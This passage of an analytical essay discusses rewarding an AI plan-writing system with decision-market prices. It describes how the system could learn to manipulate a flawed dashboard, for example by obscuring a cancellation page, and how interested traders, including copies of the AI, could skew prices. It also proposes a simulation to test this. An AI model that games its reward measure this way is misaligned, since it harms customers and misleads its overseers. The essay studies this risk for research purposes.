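Better forecasting corrects the evaluators' mistake about the redesign. But if the market's payments depend on the dashboard, traders who understand this will bid most for the obscured page, and the AI system will be rewarded for manipulation a year before it happens. Waiting for results might have given the company time to notice the angry customers. If market prices determine the reward, the system could go through fifty rounds of learning to exploit the dashboard before the first plan has finished.

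When audits settle the contracts, the reminders rank first. The company can audit a random 5 per cent of adopted plans and refund the bets on the rest, but it must then multiply the payments by 20 to keep research worthwhile. A plan with a 5 per cent chance of adoption needs another factor of 20, so its payments are multiplied by 400 in total.

Traders might know the investigators' blind spots long before the company does, and their prices would then favor plans that exploit those blind spots. If investigators recognized the harm from the obscured page in only a tenth of audits, informed traders would pay $14.60 for its contract, more than they would pay for the reminders' contract.

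When prices determine rewards, traders with outside interests may also manipulate them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a contractor who bids up its own price in the market to win a government contract. The government settles bets in only 1 per cent of cases, chosen at random, and otherwise usually follows the prices. The contractor could commit about 160 times the contract's value to manipulation and still expect to profit, because it rarely has to pay for its losing bets. If the government divided gains and losses by the probability of settling each bet, the limit would fall to about 0.8 times the contract's value, but the contractor would still be willing to lose money in the market to win the work. Copies of the AI system that writes the plans could have a similar interest in high prices, so the company should keep them out of the market.

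Training also involves far more plans than an ordinary decision. If a system proposes 1,000 plans and the company splits a 5 per cent chance of adoption evenly among the 999 that aren't ranked first, each has about one chance in 20,000, and its forecasters' payments have to be multiplied by about 20,000. Decision markets therefore suit a short list of serious proposals better than the thousands of attempts in a training run. The company could use the market's prices on that short list to train a cheaper evaluator, but a system trained against that evaluator could learn to exploit its mistakes.

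Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations don't show how a plan-writing system would respond to such rewards. In 2022 they trained only the forecasters. In 2023 the decision-maker also learned, but from the actual result of each choice. Researchers could test this in a simulated business whose true outcomes they can calculate. They could train copies of one plan-writing system on prices from the same AI traders, using the dashboard's figures to settle the bets for some copies and the true outcomes for others. If prices reflect the flaws of the measure used to settle the bets, the copies in the dashboard group should learn to hide the cancellation page, even though nobody has rewarded them for an observed result.
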